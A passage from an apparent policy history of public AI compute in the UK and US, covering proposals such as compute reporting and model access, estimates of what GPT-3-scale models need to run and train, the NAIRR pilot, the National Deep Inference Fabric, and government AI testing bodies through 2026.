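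1. **Tiered access.** Users of the UK AI Research Resource who wanted more compute would have to show that they would use it responsibly, or submit their systems to outside review.
2. **Reports on large training runs.** AI companies would tell the government about runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. A voluntary trial with willing companies could come first.
3. **Checks on customers.** Companies that sell very large amounts of compute for AI would have to find out who was buying, as banks must in order to prevent money laundering. They might check buyers against blacklists or consider whether the compute would aid human rights abuses.
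4. **Access to existing models.** The UK AI Research Resource would give academics access to frontier models through an API, as well as compute.

Only the fourth would have let outsiders examine a company's model. The five authors valued a national resource partly because it would let academics scrutinise frontier models, and argued that API access might do this more directly. The panel had not given scrutiny as a reason for the resource, so the authors were adding this purpose themselves. They referred readers to GovAI's 2022 evidence for details, and left open how to persuade companies to take part.

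Officials would have learned from the reports that a large model was coming and roughly how much compute had gone into it. The reports would not have shown what the model could do, but officials would have had time to prepare a test before its release, provided the company gave them access to the model.

Tiered access would have applied only to users of public compute, but customer checks would have covered private developers that rent compute. Companies such as Google, which train models in their own data centres, have no compute supplier to check them, so the reporting rule would have mattered more for them.

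The Alan Turing Institute (2023), which had planned the Turing Foundation Model, supported some of these ideas in evidence to a House of Lords committee that September. It suggested giving academics early access to frontier models so that more experts could help to evaluate them. It also wanted companies to share information with the government voluntarily, including how much compute they used in training, and said officials could learn more by collecting what the state already knew about large purchases of GPUs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *What role can “compute” play in AI governance?* describes how Avin was later one of 19 experts who developed the general case for governing AI through its hardware.

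### The remit and the white paper

The best defence of the panel's focus on supply is that the UK government had asked it to consider the country's compute needs and ways to meet them, not to govern AI.

The remit was not a strict limit, however. The panel said data was outside it, yet asked for data sets in its recommendation on AI. The government's call for evidence had also included a question about the risks of wider compute use, and the panel had received detailed proposals in reply.

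The government was also preparing a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on AI regulation. The panel listed it in chapter 1 among the policies that compute would support, and the government published it later the same month. A panel on computing facilities would have overstepped by recommending licences for training runs a few weeks earlier. This is also a good reason for the panel not to have recommended reporting requirements or customer checks, which would have imposed duties on private companies and probably needed legislation.

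It works less well for tiered access and access to models. Both concern the rules and services of the UK AI Research Resource, which the panel had proposed, and a white paper on regulation was not the place to decide whether a research facility should host an API. The panel had already written that public systems should provide such a platform, so it only had to repeat this in recommendation 6.

In its evidence to the Lords, the Alan Turing Institute supported the government white paper's plan to rely on existing regulators in each sector, but wanted the plan's general principles to have legal force. It also thought further measures might be needed, such as compulsory audits and technical standards written for language models.

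A month after the review, another group of government advisers gave scrutiny a much more prominent place. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) welcomed the new money for compute and listed seven things that Britain needed to be able to do with foundation models. The first was "Scrutinise", which meant a "proving ground" for rigorously testing what the models could and could not do. Infrastructure for open research was a separate item, listed fifth. Some of the difference is because the Council was writing about AI models and the panel about computers. But the UK AI Research Resource, as the panel had specified it, matched the fifth item much better than the first.

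## What the proposed resources could have done with a large model

Both panels mentioned GPT-3 or BLOOM when they explained the size of their planned machines, but neither published calculations of how long those machines would take to run or train such a model. These times can be calculated from a few figures from the panels and from papers on the models. The calculations here use an Nvidia A100 with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory as the unit of comparison.

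### Running, inspecting and adapting a model

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Computers usually store each parameter of a running model in two bytes.

- 175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 GB
- 350 GB ÷ 80 GB = 4.4 accelerators

Five accelerators can therefore hold the weights. In practice a researcher would use eight, because A100s commonly come in servers of eight and the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also gives eight as the requirement for BLOOM and for OPT-175B, Meta's imitation of GPT-3.

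Zeng and colleagues wanted more people to be able to run a model this large. They limited it to 130 billion parameters so that the weights, at 260 GB, would fit on a server with eight of the cheaper 40 GB A100s. They then stored each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes, which cut the total to 65 GB, small enough for the combined 96 GB of four RTX 3090s, a graphics card that gamers buy. The compression lowered the model's score by less than one percentage point on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and did not lower it on a broad test of knowledge.

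The UK panel's 3,000 accelerators would have filled 375 servers, enough to hold 375 copies of a model the size of GPT-3. A team working on one copy would have used less than 0.3% of the resource. Britain could have supported this work without new machines, because the 984 A100s it already had could have held about 60 copies at a generous 16 chips each, if other users had given up their access.

Looking inside the model takes little more computing than running it, but a lot of storage. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer outputs 12,288 numbers, called activations, for every token. Saving all of them at two bytes each takes about 2.4 million bytes per token. A million tokens, roughly the length of seven or eight novels, would produce about 2.4 terabytes.

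Adapting the model by retraining all its weights is harder because it takes more memory. For each weight, the usual method stores a two-byte working copy, a two-byte correction, a more precise four-byte copy and two four-byte running averages that steady the corrections. That comes to 16 bytes per weight, or 2.8 terabytes for GPT-3. The job needs at least 35 accelerators, which would take up five full servers, and the UK resource could have supported 75 such jobs at once. Researchers need fewer accelerators if they retrain only a small part of the model.

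Few academics had that much equipment. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which includes a survey of researchers, found that academics typically have one to eight GPUs for days, or for weeks at the higher end. A professor at the top of that range could run a model of GPT-3's size for a while but could not retrain all of it. Public compute on the scale of either plan would have removed that hardware limit for any model whose weights the professor could get.

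### Training one from scratch

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. Two of them run the model forward, and four work out how to correct it. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens:

- 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists almost the same total, 3.14 × 10²³.

The calculation also needs the speed an accelerator reaches in practice. An A100 can in theory perform 312 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the French model, reports 156 trillion in the fastest configuration, and *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports up to 147 trillion. Zeng and colleagues got 43.3% of the theoretical speed, but only 32.5% once they left out operations that the chips repeated to save memory. That is 101 trillion useful operations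 a second, so 100 trillion, or 10¹⁴, is a realistic round number.

- 3,000 accelerators × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) = 1.05 million seconds, or about 12 days

By the UK panel's figures, training BLOOM took 384 accelerators about 120 days, and training GLM-130B took 768 accelerators 60 days. Each run used about 46,080 accelerator-days, which the proposed 3,000 accelerators would complete in 15.4 days. The BLOOM team's own record of 1,082,990 compute hours gives 15.0 days for that model.

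Real runs take a few days longer than the 12-day estimate because they stop and start. The GLM-130B run averaged about 78 trillion useful operations per second per chip over its 60 days. One or two GPUs failed each week during the BLOOM run, and at the same failure rate per GPU, a run on 3,000 would lose one or two a day. Meta's engineers trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s and restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months.

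Training a large model also takes more computing time than the final run alone. Zeng and colleagues had more than 30 preliminary trials fail at this scale before they found settings that kept the training stable. A British team that booked the whole machine for 15 days would have needed more time beforehand to find settings that worked.

The same method gives training times for other models. The final column is for a machine of 3,600 A100s, about the largest that one American award would have bought.

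| Model | Operations to train it | 3,000 A100s | 3,600 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 12 days | 10 days |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 5.46 × 10²³ | 21 days | 18 days |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 5.63 × 10²³ | 22 days | 18 days |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 96 days | 80 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |

OpenAI has not published the total for GPT-4, which it released eight days after the UK review, so the figure in the table is Epoch AI's estimate. It fits the yearly growth rate of 4.1 times in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, since three years of that growth from GPT-3's total gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. Even if the estimate were twice the true total, a British run of the true size would have taken a year and shut out every other user.

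The UK government's review included the figures needed to predict this result. The panel cited research showing that the compute used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months, and noted that many computing systems last about five years. At one doubling every six months, the compute needed grows 1,024-fold in five years. The panel advised expanding accelerator capacity as user demand increased. That is sensible for a shared facility, but it would not have kept capacity level with company training runs.

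### What the American budget would buy

The NAIRR Task Force did not say which accelerators it expected providers to buy or at what price. Heim and Anderljung quoted $199,000 for a server with eight A100s, or about $24,900 per accelerator, including its share of the server. At that price, the 3,000 accelerators in the British plan would have cost about $75 million, though the UK panel did not give this figure.

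The Task Force expected a typical award to spend about 45% on equipment and the rest on running it. For one two-year round of awards, the sum is:

- $750 million × 45% = $337.5 million
- $337.5 million ÷ $24,900 = about 13,600 accelerators

This is an upper limit, since the same money had to cover data, software and training materials. It is also well short of the Task Force's opening target of 48 to 60 million hours on four-GPU machines. If that target was yearly, meeting it would take 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs running continuously. Older public machines would have made up part of the difference, large buyers get discounts, and the Task Force noted that its budget did not account for falling GPU prices. Still, at the published price, the first round of funding would have bought between half and two-thirds of the opening capacity.

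Working together, 13,600 accelerators could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in just under six months. But the Task Force wanted at least six awards in each round, and its cap left at most $90 million for any one machine. That would have bought about 3,600 accelerators, so the American plan would have produced several machines of roughly the British size and none much bigger. The cap served the aim of supporting many kinds of user, but it would have ruled out a frontier training run even in a year when the total budget could have paid for one.

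The Task Force required a machine that could train a trillion-parameter model, but the compute this takes depends as much on the amount of training text as on the number of parameters. Training such a model on as much text as GPT-3 would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 58 days on 3,600 accelerators. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 19 tokens per parameter, while OpenAI had used fewer than two for GPT-3. As a result, Chinchilla took nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3, although it was less than half as large. At Chinchilla's ratio, the trillion-parameter model would take 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations, or ten years on the same machine. An operator could therefore have met the specification with a machine far too small to train a good model of that size. An existing supercomputer could have been larger, because the cap on awards would not have applied to it.

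The plan left more room for work at GPT-3's scale. If 25,000 people each used 1,000 hours on the four-GPU machines, the remaining time would give each of the 40 large teams between 2.3 and 3.5 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour). That is two to three times what BLOOM used, enough to cover the failed trials too. An academic consortium could have built a model comparable to GPT-3 on the NAIRR, but at least three years after OpenAI built the original.

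### What researchers did with open models

Research on models with published weights shows how much scrutiny a small share of the proposed machines could have supported. The largest study of the period, Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Some had public weights, some were available only through a company's interface, and some were closed to the public.

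The team gave every model the same instructions and a few worked examples for each task. The 42 test scenarios included answering questions, summarising news and detecting abusive comments. On the 16 core scenarios, the team measured accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness, bias, toxicity and robustness to small changes in the wording. Developers had previously chosen their own tests, so the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had no test in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96%.

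The testers found faults that a single accuracy score would have hidden. A Microsoft and Nvidia model with 530 billion parameters scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but 38.9% when they made small changes such as adding typing errors. OPT-175B was the best of the models at predicting the text of tweets, but its error measure was 40% higher for African American English than for White English.

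The full evaluation took 4,939 test runs, $38,001 in fees to companies and about 19,500 GPU-hours for the open models. Differences between chips aside, 3,000 accelerators would do the GPU work in six and a half hours. One server with eight GPUs would take 102 days, which is more than most academics in the later survey could get. Testing BLOOM took 4,200 of the GPU-hours, about 0.4% of what its developers had used to train it. Public compute would have improved scrutiny the most for the least money if it had gone to evaluations like this, but neither panel set any aside for them.

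The main gap in the study was the absence of PaLM and Gopher, which Liang and colleagues expected to be very accurate. No amount of compute would have let them test these models, because Google and DeepMind had not given them access. The team could test Anthropic's model, which was also closed to the public, because Anthropic had given them access. They could query this model and those sold through commercial interfaces, but could not see their weights. They often did not know what data OpenAI's commercial models had been trained on.

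Open models were an imperfect substitute, because non-open models did consistently better on every core scenario. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 performed best on accuracy, robustness and fairness. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model ranked in the top three on all of them, against much larger competitors. Both companies had trained their models further to follow instructions, and the evaluators thought this explained much of the lead. Academics who used public compute to match a company's initial training run would have missed this later stage unless the company explained it.

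Meta's OPT-175B is the closest thing to a test of Anthropic's argument that academics could criticise companies' systems by replicating them. Zhang and colleagues copied GPT-3's size and most of its settings, and complained that models available only through an interface were difficult to study. They released versions with up to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. On average the copy performed about as well as GPT-3, but its biases differed. It scored worse on a test of stereotypes (69.5 against 67.2, where lower is better) but was considerably better at recognising hate speech.

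Zhang and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference on hate speech. OPT had learned from a large amount of unmoderated social media, and OpenAI might have added safety controls to the version of GPT-3 it sold. They could not tell which mattered more, since they could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's interface. OPT-175B was therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's product. Checking the second explanation would have required GPT-3's weights and a single server.

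Some questions are easier to answer on a model that researchers build for the purpose. *Pythia* (2023) describes a suite of language models of different sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare them at the same point in training and trace a behaviour back to the data. The developers used the suite to study how to reduce gender bias, how models memorise text, and how the frequency of a term in the data affects a model. Outsiders cannot do this with a company's finished model unless they have the data and the intermediate versions, even if they have full access to its weights. Stability AI, a company that makes AI models, donated the training compute for Pythia. The NAIRR or the UK AI Research Resource could have provided it instead, which is the best argument that a general research facility would contribute to scrutiny.

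### The same sums in 2025

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has about a trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3. At two bytes each, they take up 2,000 GB and fit on 25 accelerators of the 2020 type, which in practice means four whole servers. The UK panel's 3,000 accelerators could have run more than 90 copies. At half a byte per parameter, the model fits on one server. An academic with a small share of the machine the panel proposed in 2023 could therefore have studied a leading open model two years later.

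Training one of the largest models would have taken years. If the largest training runs had grown 4.1-fold a year from GPT-3 onward, they would have reached about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and the 3,000 A100s would need 38 years for one such run. The panel asked for the best accelerators available, which would have been newer and faster, but even chips with ten times the useful speed would need almost four years. By 2025 the leading company systems had passed 100,000 chips, Anthropic's distant ideal for the NAIRR, and their hardware cost billions of dollars, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

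Testing also takes more compute than it used to, because inference now uses more. If each query took 100 times as much compute as in the Stanford study, the open-model part of that study would need 1.95 million GPU-hours, far more than any university department could supply. Running it on all 3,000 accelerators would take 27 days instead of six and a half hours.

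## The US resource in operation, 2023 to 2026

Congress had not authorized or funded the Task Force's plan, so President Biden started a smaller version by executive order. On 30 October 2023 he gave the NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of the NAIRR in line with the Task Force's recommendations. The NSF opened it on 24 January 2024, four days early.

### The order and the launch

In an executive order, Biden told the NSF to bring together "distributed computational, data, model, and training resources" for AI researchers (Federal Register, 2023). Agencies that the NSF chose as partners had 45 days to report what they could contribute. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the NSF had to build the pilot from equipment that agencies already owned and whatever companies would donate.

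The instruction comes under the heading "Promoting Innovation and Competition", and its stated aims include "risk-mitigation methods for AI", trustworthy systems and commercialisation. In a separate part of the order, on the dangers of powerful models, Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public about large models with published weights, including their value for AI safety research. He did not connect these models with the NAIRR.

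Eleven federal agencies, including NIST, NASA and the Department of Energy, took part in the launch. The 25 outside partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* called the pilot a "proof of concept" that should encourage investment in the full resource. Axios (2024) noted that the NSF was already short of funds and that Congress was reluctant to spend more, although the Task Force had asked for $2.6 billion.

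The NSF divided the work into four parts. NAIRR Open gave researchers access to machines, data and models, and NAIRR Secure handled sensitive data such as health records. NAIRR Software worked on making the partners' programs compatible, and NAIRR Classroom served teachers and students. None of these parts was for testing companies' models.

The NSF said the pilot would initially support research to advance "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", as well as uses of AI in health care, the environment and infrastructure. Katie Antypas, who ran the NSF's office for advanced computing infrastructure, gave reporters examples of likely users, including a researcher who wanted access to large models to study their validation and verification, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. A year earlier, the Task Force had advised against using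 the NAIRR's testbeds to validate commercial products. It would have allowed the academic research Antypas described, but she went further than its members had in presenting the study of large models as an ordinary use.

### What the companies offered

Most of the donations with a published value were computing time. Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million in access to its computing platform, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models.

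OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on "AI safety, evaluations, and societal impacts", and up to $250,000 more for applied research and teaching at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic gave ten researchers access to its Claude model for projects related to climate change, which it had given the Task Force in 2021 as its example of a priority field.

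These were the first resources in the NAIRR reserved for examining a company's models. The sum was about 2% of the combined $51 million that Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged. Their share of all contributions was different, because FedScoop gave no value for Anthropic's access, Microsoft's models or what the other partners provided.

Testing through an interface is cheap, however. OpenAI's $1 million in credits would have covered the company fees for Stanford's 2022 evaluation about 26 times, or paid for some 10,000 studies like the one on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, at $100 each.

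OpenAI's credits let researchers query its models but did not give them the weights. The offer also depended on the company's goodwill, since OpenAI chose the purpose and could decline to renew the credits if the findings embarrassed it. The GovAI proposal of 2022 had the same weakness because it left companies free to stay out. OpenAI's participation shows that at least one leading company saw some advantage in taking part.

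Some of the non-profit partners offered more to researchers who wanted to study a model's internal workings. The Allen Institute for AI had published Dolma, one of the largest open data sets for training language models, and planned a language model called OLMo. Researchers would then have both a model and its training text, as they did with Pythia. EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open language models, offered advice on large-scale training.

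The pilot partly supports the warning from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society that a national resource would depend on the largest technology companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which dominate cloud computing, were partners from the start and gained publicity and future customers. But the pilot relied heavily on public machines, and the NSF's early projects used those first.

### Projects and allocations

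The NSF and the Department of Energy chose the first 35 projects in spring 2024. Twenty-seven ran on NSF-funded supercomputers and eight on Department of Energy systems, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Most of the 27 received time on Delta, a machine at the University of Illinois, as its operator, NCSA, reported. The Department's newest and largest supercomputers were available through a separate competition, according to its *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024).

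The number of projects then grew quickly.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 35 | First round of projects |
| About October 2024 | More than 150 | Awards for research and education |
| September 2026 | More than 800 | Research projects |
| September 2026 | About 900 | Research teams and educators |

The last two figures were announced at almost the same time. They probably differ because the NSF counted research projects, while *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, also included educators. By either count, the pilot was much smaller than the Task Force's plan, which called for enough capacity at launch to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each. The NSF said the pilot had supported "thousands of innovators and students".

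Neither total shows how many projects tested or inspected large models. The first 35 included work on the safety of language models, but also on aquatic science and crop pests. *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Bates's NSF article on the pilot's first months, describes seven projects in some detail, two of which examine language models.

Doctoral students at the University of Utah tested compressed language models for accuracy, reliability, robustness and trustworthiness. Compression lets a model such as GLM-130B fit on cheaper equipment, but a compressed model may score well on a standard test and still fail in ways the original did not. The results would help small organisations decide whether to use compressed models, and help academics who can only afford to study a large model in compressed form.

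Graduate students in environmental science at the University of California, Berkeley, were developing software to compare large models such as ChatGPT with smaller open ones. They wanted to find out how AI could give accurate answers from reliable sources in their field. This involved testing a company's model as a possible research tool rather than as a source of danger.

Bates's other examples are a search for materials that store energy, science videos for deaf students, research on proteins, and two university courses. He also mentions work on AI safety and on detecting deepfakes, without giving details. An NSF writer chose the seven examples to show the pilot's range, so two in seven is a poor estimate of evaluation's share of the whole programme. They do show that people used the pilot for evaluation, and that the NSF presented evaluation as one field of research among many.

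Bates gives the size of the allocation only for the protein project. David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a supercomputer in Texas. If each hour was on a single GPU, this was a little more than the 4,200 GPU-hours that the Stanford evaluation used to test BLOOM, and less than 0.5% of what BLOOM's developers used to train it. Even if each hour covered a server with eight GPUs, the total would be less than 4% of the GPU-hours used to train BLOOM. An allocation of that size would support serious testing of an open model, but not training a comparable one.

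The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on a request, whereas the Task Force had wanted a cap. Reviewers considered applications every month instead of every quarter. *NAIRR Program*, a page from ALCF, the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, stated that applications received by the 15th would get a decision by the end of the month, though the pilot's guidance allowed another month. Successful projects ran for a year. A tester with several weeks' notice of a release could therefore have had computing time beforehand, but would still have needed the company to provide the model.

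### The National Deep Inference Fabric

A separate NSF grant funded the nearest thing to a public facility for examining large models. In 2024 the agency awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by the computer scientist David Bau. The service runs large models with published weights on shared GPUs and lets researchers study their internals over the internet.

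A researcher writes an experiment as a program on an ordinary computer, using a free software package called NNsight. The program specifies which activations to record while the model runs, and which to change. The researcher sends the program to the service, which already has the model loaded. The servers run the experiment and return only the results the researcher asked for.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The researcher asks the model for the capital of France, then for the capital of Italy, and during the second run replaces the activations in one layer with those from the first. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that layer carries the information about the country. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information travels. A commercial interface that returns only text does not allow this experiment.

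The service has hosted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3. A university group would need two servers with eight A100s each to run it on its own. Many users can share the service's running copy, so a student with a laptop can experiment on the model. Running the experiments on the servers that host the model also avoids sending terabytes of activations over the internet.

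Llama is Meta's own product, so a study of Llama's internals is direct evidence about a commercial model, unlike a study of an academic replica such as BLOOM. This was possible because Meta had chosen to publish the weights. Researchers cannot use the service to study the internals of OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models, because those companies do not publish the weights.

The arrangement closely resembles Toby Shevlane's proposal in *Structured access* that developers run outsiders' analysis programs on private models. The NSF has paid for a working example of this, except that a company would also have to check that the results did not reveal too much about its model.

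### The government's own testers

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute at NIST signed agreements directly with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release, according to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Neither the Task Force's plan nor the pilot could guarantee such access, and the agreements did not depend on a public supercomputer.

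NIST also contributed resources to the NAIRR pilot as a partner agency, but this does not mean that its testers used the pilot's machines. Every user Bates names is at a university. NIST's testers may have used some public compute for open-weight models, which someone has to run before they can be tested, but the published accounts of the pilot do not mention this.

The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The full $10 million would have bought about 50 eight-GPU servers at the list price Heim and Anderljung quoted in 2022, with nothing left for staff, so the center had good reason to borrow compute.

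The *American Leadership in AI Act*, an April 2026 bill by members of Congress Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, would have the testing center draw on computing resources from industry, government, federal laboratories, universities and non-profits. A later part of the bill would create the NAIRR. The bill does not name the NAIRR as a source of compute for the testers, but its list of sources is broad enough to include it. The bill would also bar any agency from using information a company gave the center to regulate that company, and would leave companies free to refuse to share data.

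That June the House of Representatives' science committee approved separate bills for the testing center and the NAIRR. Several members thought the center needed more money. Its bill would authorise $20 million a year, and Obernolte proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee added research on explainability and interpretability, which aim to show how a model reaches its outputs, to the center's bill. The committee listed only technical changes and a requirement for compatible resources among its amendments to the NAIRR bill.

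In the same month, an executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Participation was formally voluntary for companies. The order probably moved official testing further from the NAIRR, because classified work would be hard to do on a resource that the NSF had built for open university research.

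### The CREATE AI Act

The NAIRR still had no permanent legal basis. Members of both parties had introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 to provide one, and the House science committee approved it in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a new version in March 2025. Four senators introduced a much shorter one in April 2026.

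The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) with the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), both as introduced. The two bills differ most on examining AI models.

| Subject | House bill, March 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Spur innovation, improve access, improve research capacity, and support the testing and evaluation of AI systems | Advance AI research and research that uses AI, and develop the workforce's AI skills |
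| Models | An API giving structured access to AI models | Models, with no method of access |
| Testbeds | Access arranged with NIST, and a catalogue | Testbeds, with no detail |
| Compute for safety and related research | A "significant percentage" each year, with priority when demand exceeds supply | No clause |
| Audits of research on the NAIRR | Required | No clause |
| Federal staff as users | Allowed, if their agency's mission requires it | Allowed on the same terms |
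| Federal money | No sum | No sum |

The 2025 House text comes closer to a plan for scrutiny of AI systems than anything the Task Force wrote. Its fourth purpose is to support testing of AI systems "developed and deployed in the United States", which would include companies' products. The API is the kind of platform that GovAI requested in 2022 and the Task Force left out. Obernolte and Beyer also restored the reserved share for trustworthy AI that the Task Force had dropped between its interim and final reports.

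Obernolte and Beyer's clauses do not say whose models the API would offer, and they do not oblige any company to take part. The reserved compute would go to work on privacy, ethics, safety and similar subjects, but also to "other topics that demonstrate that a project is in the public interest". A study of drought-resistant wheat could qualify, so an administrator could meet the requirement without supporting any tests of large models. The audits, as in the Task Force's draft, would cover research and AI systems developed on the NAIRR.

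The Senate sponsors removed most of this. Researchers could still test models under their bill, because it would count such work as AI research and let federal testers apply for computing time. But it would not require officials to offer structured access or favour safety projects. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* lists structured access as a feature of the new bill, but the phrase appears only in the House version.

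In their statements, the senators talked about safety in general terms. Martin Heinrich wanted to widen access to AI and put "the right safeguards in place". Todd Young stressed competition with China. Cory Booker hoped the bill would prevent a few large companies from shaping the future of AI research on their own.

Obernolte made a similar argument when the House committee took up his bill. He feared that advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at companies that could afford it, and wanted it to continue at universities. Academic researchers might well examine companies' work more freely than the companies' own staff, but Obernolte was asking for advanced research to take place in more institutions, as Li and Etchemendy had in 2020.

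The committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026. It first adopted a replacement text from Obernolte, which its summary describes as making "conforming and technical changes". According to the committee, the bill would let more researchers "develop and test advanced AI systems". LegiScan's tracking page *US HB2385* showed no further action in early September.

Obernolte also put the NAIRR into a larger draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would override many state AI laws for three years and set safety rules for frontier models. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the NAIRR would provide data and compute to researchers in universities, government and the private sector, and could accept donations from companies. A House Democratic commission on AI declined to support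 the draft. The dispute over state laws could therefore delay the NAIRR, although nobody on the science committee had objected to it.

### From pilot to permanent service

The pilot continued without the law. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still operating. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, gave the NAIRR a continuing role. According to a summary by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the NAIRR should promote open-source and open-weight models, which the administration considered essential for academic research and a possible global standard. It should also have "lean and sustainable" operations and work with private companies to connect researchers with AI resources.

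Support for open-weight models, which the National Deep Inference Fabric depends on, could help scrutiny more than another supercomputer would. But the administration's stated reasons were research and American influence over global standards. The policy also does nothing for outsiders who want to study models that companies keep private.

In September 2025 the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations center. In its announcement, the agency said many researchers and teachers lacked the tools to investigate fundamental questions about AI and to train students. Full proposals were due by 4 February 2026 (NSF, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, 2025). The House Science Committee (2026), in a briefing for a hearing that January, likewise described the pilot as a means of expanding access.

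The NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs on 4 August 2026. It said the programme was intended "to drive AI-enabled scientific discovery and innovation across disciplines". Each hub would bring together universities, state and local governments, companies and philanthropists to build shared computing facilities. The agency planned up to ten hubs, with no more than one per state or region (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

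Most of the machines would have to come from the other partners. According to Bennet, the NSF would pay for coordination, training and course development rather than funding infrastructure outright. The NSF encouraged the hubs to connect to the NAIRR so that researchers could use capacity elsewhere when their own ran out. Each hub would match its training to local employers' needs. The programme's aims are science and jobs, though a hub could let its researchers test AI models.

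On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run the NAIRR's operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Both belong to universities that had a member on the Task Force, and the member from Texas, Dan Stanzione, still led the Texas center. The NSF awarded $35 million over five years. The Task Force had budgeted $370 million over six years for the operator, nearly nine times as much per year.

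The award pays for services, not for the large training machine the Task Force wanted. The nearest equivalent is Horizon, a supercomputer the NSF was funding separately at the Texas center. Bates reported that it would have 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera, the NSF's largest existing system, and would begin operating in 2026. Stanzione expected the facility housing it to provide computing that NAIRR users would need.

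According to the NSF's announcement, the operations center is meant to expand access to advanced AI research and contribute to "American leadership in science and technology". Ashley Atkins, the center's deputy director, said the programme focused on basic research that leads to "start-ups, products, services and discovery". She also linked the programme to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI.

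In the San Diego center's account, Bruch lists four goals for the NAIRR. The first three are scientific discovery, training, and wider use of public and private resources, and the last is to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust". Interpretability researchers often study the internal workings of models, so this goal covers one of the main technical forms of scrutiny more explicitly than the Task Force's goal of trustworthy AI did.

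The operations center must coordinate the organisations that supply resources, connect their data, models and software, run a single web portal and help users. It must also set up a forum where researchers can say what they need, which those who study large models could use to ask for more access than a commercial interface provides. Its listed duties do not include testing AI models.

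## The UK resource and the state's own testers, 2023 to 2026

The British government set up its own team to test frontier models, which the review panel had not proposed, and promised it priority on the computers the panel had asked for. The computers and the testing team began in spring 2023 as separate plans with separate budgets, and officials brought them together that autumn.

### From the Budget to Bletchley

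Nine days after the UK review came out, Jeremy Hunt announced about £900 million in his Budget for an exascale supercomputer and the UK AI Research Resource. The resource's share was £100 million, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. UKRI linked the money to the panel's recommendation.

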